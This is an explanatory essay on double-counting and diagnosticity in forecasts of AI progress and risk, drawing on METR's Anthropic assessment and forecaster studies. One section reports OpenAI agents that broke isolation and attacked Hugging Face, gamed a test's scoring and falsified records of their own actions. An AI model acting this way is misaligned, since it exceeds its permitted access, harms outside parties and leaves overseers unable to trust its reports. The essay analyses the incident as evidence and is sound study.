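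People also treat several sources as independent when all of them rely on one, like the ten friends in the previous section who repeated one forecaster. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a credence in T from 20% to 43%. If four analysts repeat the report and a reader treats them as independent, the ratio becomes 3⁴, or 81, and the credence rises to 95%. The mistake is just as large when the evidence is reassuring. If an audit finds nothing wrong, and a clean result is a third as likely in worlds headed for catastrophe as in other worlds, the audit should lower a catastrophe estimate from 20% to about 8%. Treating four commentators who cite the audit as independent would lower it to 0.3%.

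The remedy is to ask how probable each further opinion was, given the opinions already heard, if T is true and if T is false. The opinion of an analyst who would have repeated the report either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of T. If an analyst who checks the data would endorse the report 90% of the time when T is true and 75% of the time when it is false, the endorsement has a ratio of 1.2 and raises the probability from 43% to 47%.

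*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI adviser's judgment as independent of their own although the two share information. The overlap hurts this person's judgment in two ways. The adviser has less to add than they think, and they count the shared information twice. A forecaster who reads a report and then asks a chatbot that has read the same report is in this position.

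The last mistake is to start from a prior that already reflects the observation. Suppose someone adopts a forecaster's published figure of 50% for T without noticing that the forecaster reached it because of E. They then apply the ratio of 4 and get 80%. The arithmetic is the same as in the January and March example, but the error is harder to catch because this person considered E only once. Avoiding it requires a prior known to predate the evidence.

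### When a second update is correct

The rule that prevents these errors in a chain also shows when a second update is legitimate:

P(R given E) = P(R given T and E) × P(T given E) + P(R given not-T and E) × P(not-T given E)

E appears in every term. It changes the probability of T, and it may also change the probability of catastrophe given T and given not-T. If T screens off E from R, the second effect is zero and the formula reduces to Jeffrey's rule, which gave 20%.

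Suppose the new system also lied to its developers, and that among worlds with the same timelines, this makes E twice as probable in those headed for catastrophe as in the others. The 30% chance of catastrophe given T becomes 46%, and the 10% chance given not-T becomes 18%. With T at 50%, R should now be about 32%. The move from 14% to 20% came from E's evidence about timelines, and the move from 20% to 32% came from the lying, about which T carries no information. The second move uses a ratio of 2, which is the ratio with T held fixed. The person who reached 50% instead applied the ratio for timelines, which had already been used to update T.

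The objection "you already counted that" is sometimes wrong, because it applies only to the part of an observation that an earlier update used, and most observations have other parts.

When the overlap between pieces of evidence is too complex to calculate, a model's structure can limit the effect of double-counting. The Digital Consciousness Model, which estimates whether AI systems are conscious, treats its indicators as independent once the feature they point to is known. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, since many indicators reflect capabilities with a common origin. It considers the risk of double-counting smaller, however, because possibly redundant indicators act through shared features that have their own prior probabilities. In the chain, likewise, someone's catastrophe estimate stays at or below 30% however many times they double-count evidence for T, as long as they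 let the evidence act only through T.

### Experiments on correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is economists' term for failing to allow for overlapping sources. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it by asking people to estimate an unknown number from the noisy estimates of four computers, A to D. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate directly and heard about the rest through intermediaries, each of whom reported the average of A's estimate and one other computer's. The subjects knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the other three estimates with simple arithmetic, and both groups therefore had the same information.

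Suppose A estimates 20 and the other three each estimate 10. The right answer is the average, 12.5. The second group sees 20, 15, 15 and 15, and anyone who averages those gets 16.25, because A's estimate is in all four messages and so gets five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject from 0 (fully allows for the overlap between messages) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who received overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who did not. Raising the stakes, which roughly doubled average earnings, barely changed the medians, which were 0.65 and 0.02. Three other variants with overlapping messages gave medians between 0.24 and 0.39. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0.00, though individual scores still varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that complexity is the main reason people ignore the overlap,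 and that people's beliefs swing too much in response to what they call the "telling and re-telling of stories". In their 2013 working paper, ignoring the overlap also distorted prices in an experimental asset market.

The result for the simple version is encouraging, since many people can evidently correct for overlap when they see it. But forecasters usually don't see the overlap, because few sources list the other sources they used.

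*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) derives correlation neglect from a more general weakness, a failure to reason through what would follow if some unobserved fact were true. People with this weakness treat two unknowns as independent unless their past observations connect the two. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Levy and colleagues proved in 2022 that a sender can lead an audience that neglects correlation to essentially any belief, without lying, by sending enough suitably correlated messages.

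In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann found a related mistake that works through memory. Participants received news about hypothetical companies, and identical news always came with the same story and image. New items reminded them of earlier matching ones, and they changed their beliefs too much. An alarming story about AI may remind a reader of earlier alarming stories but not dull ones, so that the reader counts the alarming ones again.

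### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The report examines how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, and METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

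METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025.

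According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) points out that METR wasn't confident about the bottleneck finding and that Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

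Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That is a fair reading, and it is a reason to trust METR's estimate more than the public data alone would justify. But METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence when they settled on "about twice", so a reader who accepts that figure and then raises it to account for the redacted evidence double-counts that evidence. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

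### The forecast of 10 November

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Their milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the project member with the shortest timelines, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

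They used six methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress, with settings checked against the filtered model |
| AI's boost to software research per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 | The index; staff self-reports for the December date |
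| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Self-reported speed-up of staff | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | The assumption that AI can keep accelerating through software alone |

Six methods point to 2027 or the middle of 2028, but they corroborate those dates less strongly than six independent methods would. METR's estimate drives the filtered model, which informs the settings of the extrapolation below it. Staff self-reports appear in two rows. Davidson's toy model assumes the feedback that would produce an early date. That leaves roughly three sources: METR's estimate, the automation graph and the self-reports. All three rest on information from inside Anthropic. Apart from the July variant in the third row, the two methods closest to METR's estimate give the earliest dates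 among the methods based on a measurement.

Lifland and colleagues did not multiply the six together as if they were independent. They acknowledge that METR's report was the biggest single influence on them, and their forecast is later than the filtered model's. But readers who see six agreeing rows may mistake them for six independent pieces of evidence.

The self-reports can also be double-counted through the prior. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already begun extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers, alongside revenue and METR's separate measurements of task length. Someone who starts from the August forecast and treats the whole November extrapolation of staff speed-ups as new evidence would count the reports from before August twice. Only the reports since then are new, and they may also be weak evidence. In May, METR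 (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey of this kind and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was below 4%. A surprise that large permits a large update, because the limit described earlier (a credence can rise at most from p to p/q) is loose when q is that small. But METR's measurement is uncertain, so a surprising result is partly evidence that the measurement is wrong. If the report was ten times as probable under a true acceleration of 1.7 or more as under a smaller one, a 4% credence should rise to 29%. The filtered model instead keeps only the runs with an acceleration of 1.7, which amounts to assuming the figure is certain.

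The group's defence would be that its model was wrong in August and that 4% was never a sensible prior. The group spent part of the forecast looking for what had gone wrong in the model, without reaching strong conclusions. Evidence that came out between August and November favours this defence.

### What was already public

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts after METR's report because he "had already made major ones". About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Documentation for a later Haiku model put the acceleration on the benchmark index at about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz found it strange that so many people were surprised, including METR's staff and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In *Quickly, There’s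 No Time*, published on 18 November, he complained that many of the revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously".

Earlier, in June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though it said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total, so it was weak evidence that anything had sped up.

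An example with invented numbers shows what Mowshowitz gets right and what he doesn't. In this example, the evidence public before November had a likelihood ratio of 3 for a superhuman researcher by 2028, and METR's November report added a further 1.5. Someone who had followed the earlier evidence went from 20% to 43%, and then to 53% in November. Someone who had ignored it should jump from 20% to 53%, and Mowshowitz is right that this jump is an overdue correction. But a third person, who had followed the earlier evidence, might see others jump and apply the full ratio of 4.5 to a credence already at 43%. That person would reach 77% by counting the earlier evidence twice.

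Mowshowitz also asked whether people really needed to hear from METR's staff before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying. Many reasonably did. A company may overstate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid triggering its own safety rules, and an outside evaluator with access to the data has less reason to do either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of understatement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

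The new information in November was the data on unreleased models, METR's guess that AI caused most of the current acceleration, its tentative finding that no obvious bottleneck lay ahead, and the fact that outsiders had looked. Most of the trend in the index was not new.

### The case for a large update

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers.

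1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as before for progress as a whole to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the improvement rate depends on the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
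3. Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so the boost has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

She means that researchers would do ten days' work each day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She found that the figure lines up "surprisingly well" with Anthropic staff's informal reports of a 12-fold boost.

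The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's reviewers had employee surveys and about fifteen interviews among their evidence, and Anthropic redacted the reviewers' reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. If staff opinion was among those reasons, the figures of 10 and 12 come partly from the same people. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how much the sources overlap. The square in Cotra's second step also magnifies any error in the first. A speed-up of 1.4, the figure from all developers' models, would imply a much smaller boost to labour.

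People who had stated in advance what they would conclude were better placed to avoid both double-counting and stubbornness. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a claim about an earlier Anthropic model. The post called a real fourfold speed-up very unlikely, but said that believing in one would cut its median timeline from about 4 years to about 1.3. If Cotra's figure of 10 is even roughly right, that condition has been met, and what the post said before anyone saw METR's report implies a large revision.

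Commentators then retold the report. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) wrote that METR believed almost all of the acceleration was due to AI, though METR had guessed perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Linch also cited Cotra's estimate. Cotra had thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post four days before their own forecast came out. Someone who read METR, Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Linch in the same fortnight had read four sources, but perhaps only one and a half independent ones. The later sources added reasoning, which can justify a change of mind if it is good, but almost no data.

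### One report and several beliefs

METR's report also bears on more than one belief. Davidson distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence. He updated strongly on the first claim and moderately on the second.

He breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort (unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back), and more effort produces more capable AI. He became much more confident in the first stage and slightly more confident in the other two. The speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without faster growth in computing power, but not against the moderate view that computing power will cap the acceleration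 at several times today's pace.

Davidson observes that people who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour should update more on the last stage, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up, because something must explain the faster progress. This is explaining away, and it limits how much one observation can support the stages together. One observed doubling can strongly support one stage or moderately support several, but crediting the whole doubling to each of the three stages counts it three times.

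Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable after the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that people with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything. They expect that step to be slow because, for example, data from other fields is hard to collect. He also suspects that computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, drove some of the acceleration.

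The formula for a second update shows what is at stake. Let T be a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and R be AI that surpasses experts at virtually everything by then. R is close to impossible without T, so P(R) is P(T) times P(R given T). Imagine that METR's report raises someone's T from 20% to 60%:

| | P(R given T), before and after | P(R) before | P(R) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is silent on the second step | 50%, 50% | 10% | 30% |
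| The report slightly strengthens the second step | 50%, 60% | 10% | 36% |
| A sceptic about the second step | 10%, 10% | 2% | 6% |

Tadepalli's view of the evidence belongs in the first or third row and Davidson's in the second. Davidson's extra six points are not double-counting, because he adds them on the grounds that the feedback between AI and AI research looks stronger, which we can't learn from T alone. The sceptic's estimate triples but is still low. Tadepalli makes a good case that the last step needs its own evidence, but sceptics who shorten their timelines to a superhuman researcher still have to raise their estimate of what might follow.

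Other forecasters' revisions show how much disagreement remained after the report. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

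The report affects catastrophe estimates mainly by shortening timelines. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither finding is much evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would be aligned. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align one, but they held a similar view before November. Their catastrophe estimates should therefore rise only as much as the shorter timelines imply, including the effect of having less time for safety work. Anyone who also feels that the report makes alignment look harder should be able to name the finding responsible.

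## Diagnosticity: which observations separate optimists from pessimists

METR's November report shortened many people's timelines, but it did little to settle whether powerful AI will be dangerous. People could have predicted that AI would speed up AI research whether they expected humans to keep control of advanced AI or to lose it.

Diagnosticity is how strongly an observation separates rival hypotheses. The hypotheses here are two models of the world, each a set of assumptions about how AI develops and how people respond to it, and the measure is the likelihood ratio between them:

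diagnosticity of E = P(E given the optimistic model) / P(E given the pessimistic model)

The further the likelihood ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the observation should move someone who is undecided between the models. Intelligence analysts make the same comparison using matrices of hypotheses and evidence.

### Quiet years and vivid disasters

Suppose the optimistic model gives a 0.99 chance of getting through next year without an AI disaster, and the pessimistic model gives 0.97, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Someone who starts out evenly divided between the models would put 49.5% on the pessimistic one after a year without disaster, and about 45% after ten. So when an optimist cites another year without disaster, it is very weak evidence for their view.

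A quiet year is stronger evidence against a pessimist who named a date. Someone who gave a 30% chance of disaster next year gave a 70% chance of a quiet one. The likelihood ratio is 1.41 in the optimist's favor, so credence in the pessimist's model should fall from 50% to 41%.

Terrible events can also be weak evidence. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and share the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 62% estimate for a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050. If such an event happens, they can rationally raise the 5% to at most 8.1% (5% divided by 0.62). A disaster next year could move them further, because they thought it less likely to happen so soon.

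### When the same news pushes people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two sides can both be reasoning correctly when they see the same news and each grows more confident. In its example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

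Two people must move in the same direction if the disputed hypothesis is the only thing that affects the chance of the observation, and they agree on that chance both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. To move in opposite directions, they need a third factor, like the colour of Smith's pieces, that also affects the observation. When Jern and colleagues generated random problems with such a factor, perfect reasoners moved further apart in 5% to 12% of them.

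One of the studies Jern and colleagues reinterpret resembles the debate about AI accidents. The psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became less confident. Jern and colleagues suggest, without claiming to know, that supporters thought breakdowns were inevitable but containable, while opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger.

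Here is an AI version with invented numbers. An optimist and a pessimist agree on the chance that a serious but contained AI incident will happen this year:

| | If people will keep control of AI | If they will lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are normal, and safeguards catch most of them | 60% | 30% |
| A safe technology rarely has serious faults | 5% | 40% |

The optimist gives the first row an 80% chance and loss of control a 10% chance. The pessimist gives each a 30% chance. If a contained incident then happens and both update without error, the optimist's estimate of loss of control falls to 6.8% and the pessimist's rises to 42.4%.

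If the optimist and the pessimist had learned only that no contained incident had happened, they would have had to move the other way, the optimist up to 12.9% and the pessimist down to 25.6%. This distinguishes them from people who read every outcome as confirmation. Jern and colleagues call that error "inevitable belief reinforcement" and give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

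The disagreement also shouldn't last. The incident was more probable if faults are normal, so it raises the pessimist's credence in the first row from 30% to 58.5%. A second contained incident would lower the pessimist's estimate of loss of control to 35.2%, and a third would lower it to 25.9%, below its starting value. Nothing in the table would justify a pessimist still growing more worried after the fifth contained incident.

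Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* applies a stricter test based on conservation of expected evidence, under which nobody should be able to predict which way the news will push their opinions. His *Rational Polarization* argues that differences in background belief can't justify predictable shifts under the standard theory. He concludes that the standard theory is too strict, since people often predict such shifts in their own opinions.

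Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a medical puzzle with two conflicting test results. Of those who had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis when that was the correct response, compared with 22% in a control group. So people respond to the structure of a problem, but many get it wrong.

### What 22 forecasters said would change their minds

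The best data on diagnosticity in the AI debate come from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and a concerned group of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or the start of a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than most catastrophe estimates, because it leaves out worlds in which large numbers of people survive but hold no power.

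The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely converged. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policymakers' growing attention to AI, not anything a sceptic had said.

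Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants gave the chance of the event and their catastrophe estimate if it happened. The institute calculated what their catastrophe estimate would have to be if the event didn't happen.

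It scored the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. A credence p carries an uncertainty of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. In the institute's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance to AI showing by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her catastrophe estimate would be 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.2173 now and would average 0.2128 after she learned the answer. The difference of 0.0045 is about 2% of what she would gain from a crystal ball that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as a relatively good question, though the event is only 1.6 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

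The table gives group medians for some of the questions, all about events by 2030. The figures in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
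| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers spend a year at war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| A deadly cyberattack | 20% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

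The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data behind the study, uses a question about a deadly cyberattack as an example of one with no value of information. Fast economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, also had none for the median person in either group.

For both optimists and pessimists, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants assume that trusted peers would update only if they had learned something surprising. But forecasters who wait for each other to update may not respond to evidence they can all see.

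The institute also measured value of discrimination, or how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people. The question about copying and evading shutdown did best, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael, from the concerned group, at 22.9%. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would widen. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. On average, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

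That is discouraging, but it measures how far each person expects to move rather than how well the question tests the two views. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Someone undecided between those two forecasts should therefore multiply the odds on the concerned view by 25 if evaluators find these abilities, and by about 0.76 if they don't. Few questions in the study were as diagnostic.

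Suppose a sceptic's 0.1% estimate of catastrophe came entirely from giving 0.4% credence to the concerned model, under which catastrophe has a 25% probability. The finding would raise that credence to 9.1% and the sceptic's catastrophe estimate to 2.3%. The median sceptic said 1%, which is lower but not drastically so.

Timelines explain some of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%), but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics.

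Some of the sceptics' short-range forecasts have since proved wrong. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve.

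In 2023, sceptics said that progress in most AI abilities wouldn't change their catastrophe estimates. But many also defended those low estimates by saying that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous. If they misjudged how fast things would change in the first three years, that defence is weaker, and they should raise their estimates by more than their 2023 answers imply.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

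In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early reports, such as Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), described one agent trying to steal the answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been sharing messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being caught. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

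Alexander gives the pessimistic reading in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before that investigation. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, but nobody told them not to, and "that's how misalignment was always going to work". He thinks training AI to complete tasks teaches it to pursue success in ways its makers didn't intend. Pessimists can also point to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

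Optimists see the same facts as an engineering failure. The test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been badly built (Alexander himself lists all three). Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that talk of an AI "civilization" distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI. On this view, the missed warnings are somewhat reassuring, because a more careful company would have caught the problem. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming, but that was a month before the investigators reported the falsified records.

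The 2023 study is a rough guide to what each side had predicted. The concerned group's median probability of a deadly cyberattack by 2030 was twice the sceptics'. Its median probability that developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power was six times the sceptics' (30% against 5%). The break-in doesn't match either event, but it seems fair to start by assuming that in 2023 the pessimists would have thought it two to six times as likely as the optimists would have.

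By mid-2026 the gap was probably smaller. Everyone who followed the field knew that AI systems cheated on tests and had become excellent hackers, and Alexander calls the incident a natural result of those two facts. The size of the update then depends on which kind of optimism the pessimist is arguing with. The chances below are guesses at what each model would have given, early in 2026, to an incident of this kind by the end of the year:

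| Model | Credence before | Chance of the incident | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training makes agents pursue success in ways that safeguards won't contain | 20% | 70% | 38.9% |
| Agents cheat where a test lets them, and engineers learn to stop it | 40% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Language models imitate decent people and rarely break serious rules | 40% | 5% | 5.6% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 40% on the first model, 5% on the second and 2% on the third, this person's catastrophe estimate rises from 10.8% to 18.4%. Someone who had never believed the third model, and started with 20% on the first and 80% on the second, would go only from 12% to 14.1%. The incident is strong evidence against optimism based on imitation, with a ratio of 14, and weak evidence against optimism based on engineering, with a ratio of 1.4. (A model could understand human values very well and still fall under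 the second row.)

The details change these figures somewhat. An engineering optimist would probably have thought cheating by a lone agent more likely than cooperation among hundreds, so the scale of the attack favours the pessimists. People found out within weeks, and OpenAI let outside investigators in, which favours the optimists. If the likelihood ratios for these two pieces of evidence were 2 and 0.6, they would nearly cancel.

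### Does each view fit any result?

Each camp accuses the other of holding a view that no result could count against. Pessimists can treat good behaviour as pretence and bad behaviour as proof, while optimists can treat every accident as a bug and every recovery as a sign that the system works. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander complains that sceptics used to dismiss arguments about AI as relying on "magic", and that companies then did the supposedly magical things by ordinary means.

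The 2023 study contains some evidence for the charge. One question asked about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, lower than the 23% they gave if it didn't happen. The wording may have differed and the medians may come from different people. Still, if a group can't say in advance whether deadly accidents should raise or lower its estimate, its members could later defend either reaction.

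However, both sides did commit to numbers. The concerned group's median forecast would drop to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment that careful experts accept, and the sceptics' median would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities described above. Since the forecasts would change this much, neither view is unfalsifiable. The two groups agree about most of what will happen soon, so little of the news separates them.

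Pessimists also point out that they predicted this kind of behaviour, and Semafor notes that safety researchers had warned of it for decades. They deserve some credit, but a warning with no date or probability is hard to score. "AI will eventually cheat in dangerous ways" was compatible with the incident happening in 2026, in 2040, or in a form nobody would have recognized. Alexander claims that nothing about the incident was conceptually new. If he fully expected it, he shouldn't be much more worried than he was in June, though people who thought it wouldn't happen should revise their views.

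More facts about the incident could separate the two readings better than the break-in did. The Decoder reports that METR proposed questions for a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would deal with the cause. An engineering optimist should expect investigators to trace the behaviour to a few faulty training tasks, and expect it to stop once developers repair them, while a pessimist should expect it to return in a subtler form. If both write down their odds before the next model comes out, its behaviour will be evidence for one view over the other.

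## Language models' grasp of human values

The Hugging Face break-in counted most against the idea that language models behave decently because they learned from decent people. A more careful argument for optimism starts from the smaller claim that language models turned out to be good at working out what people want, which some of the people most worried about AI had expected to be hard to achieve. If so, those people should worry less than they did.

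Matthew Barnett made this argument about GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It runs as follows:

1. MIRI expected two things to be hard. One was specifying human values, meaning producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The other was getting an AI to care about that function.
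2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. People can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and usually get a sensible answer.
3. So one of the two obstacles is smaller than MIRI expected, and its researchers should think alignment is easier than they used to.

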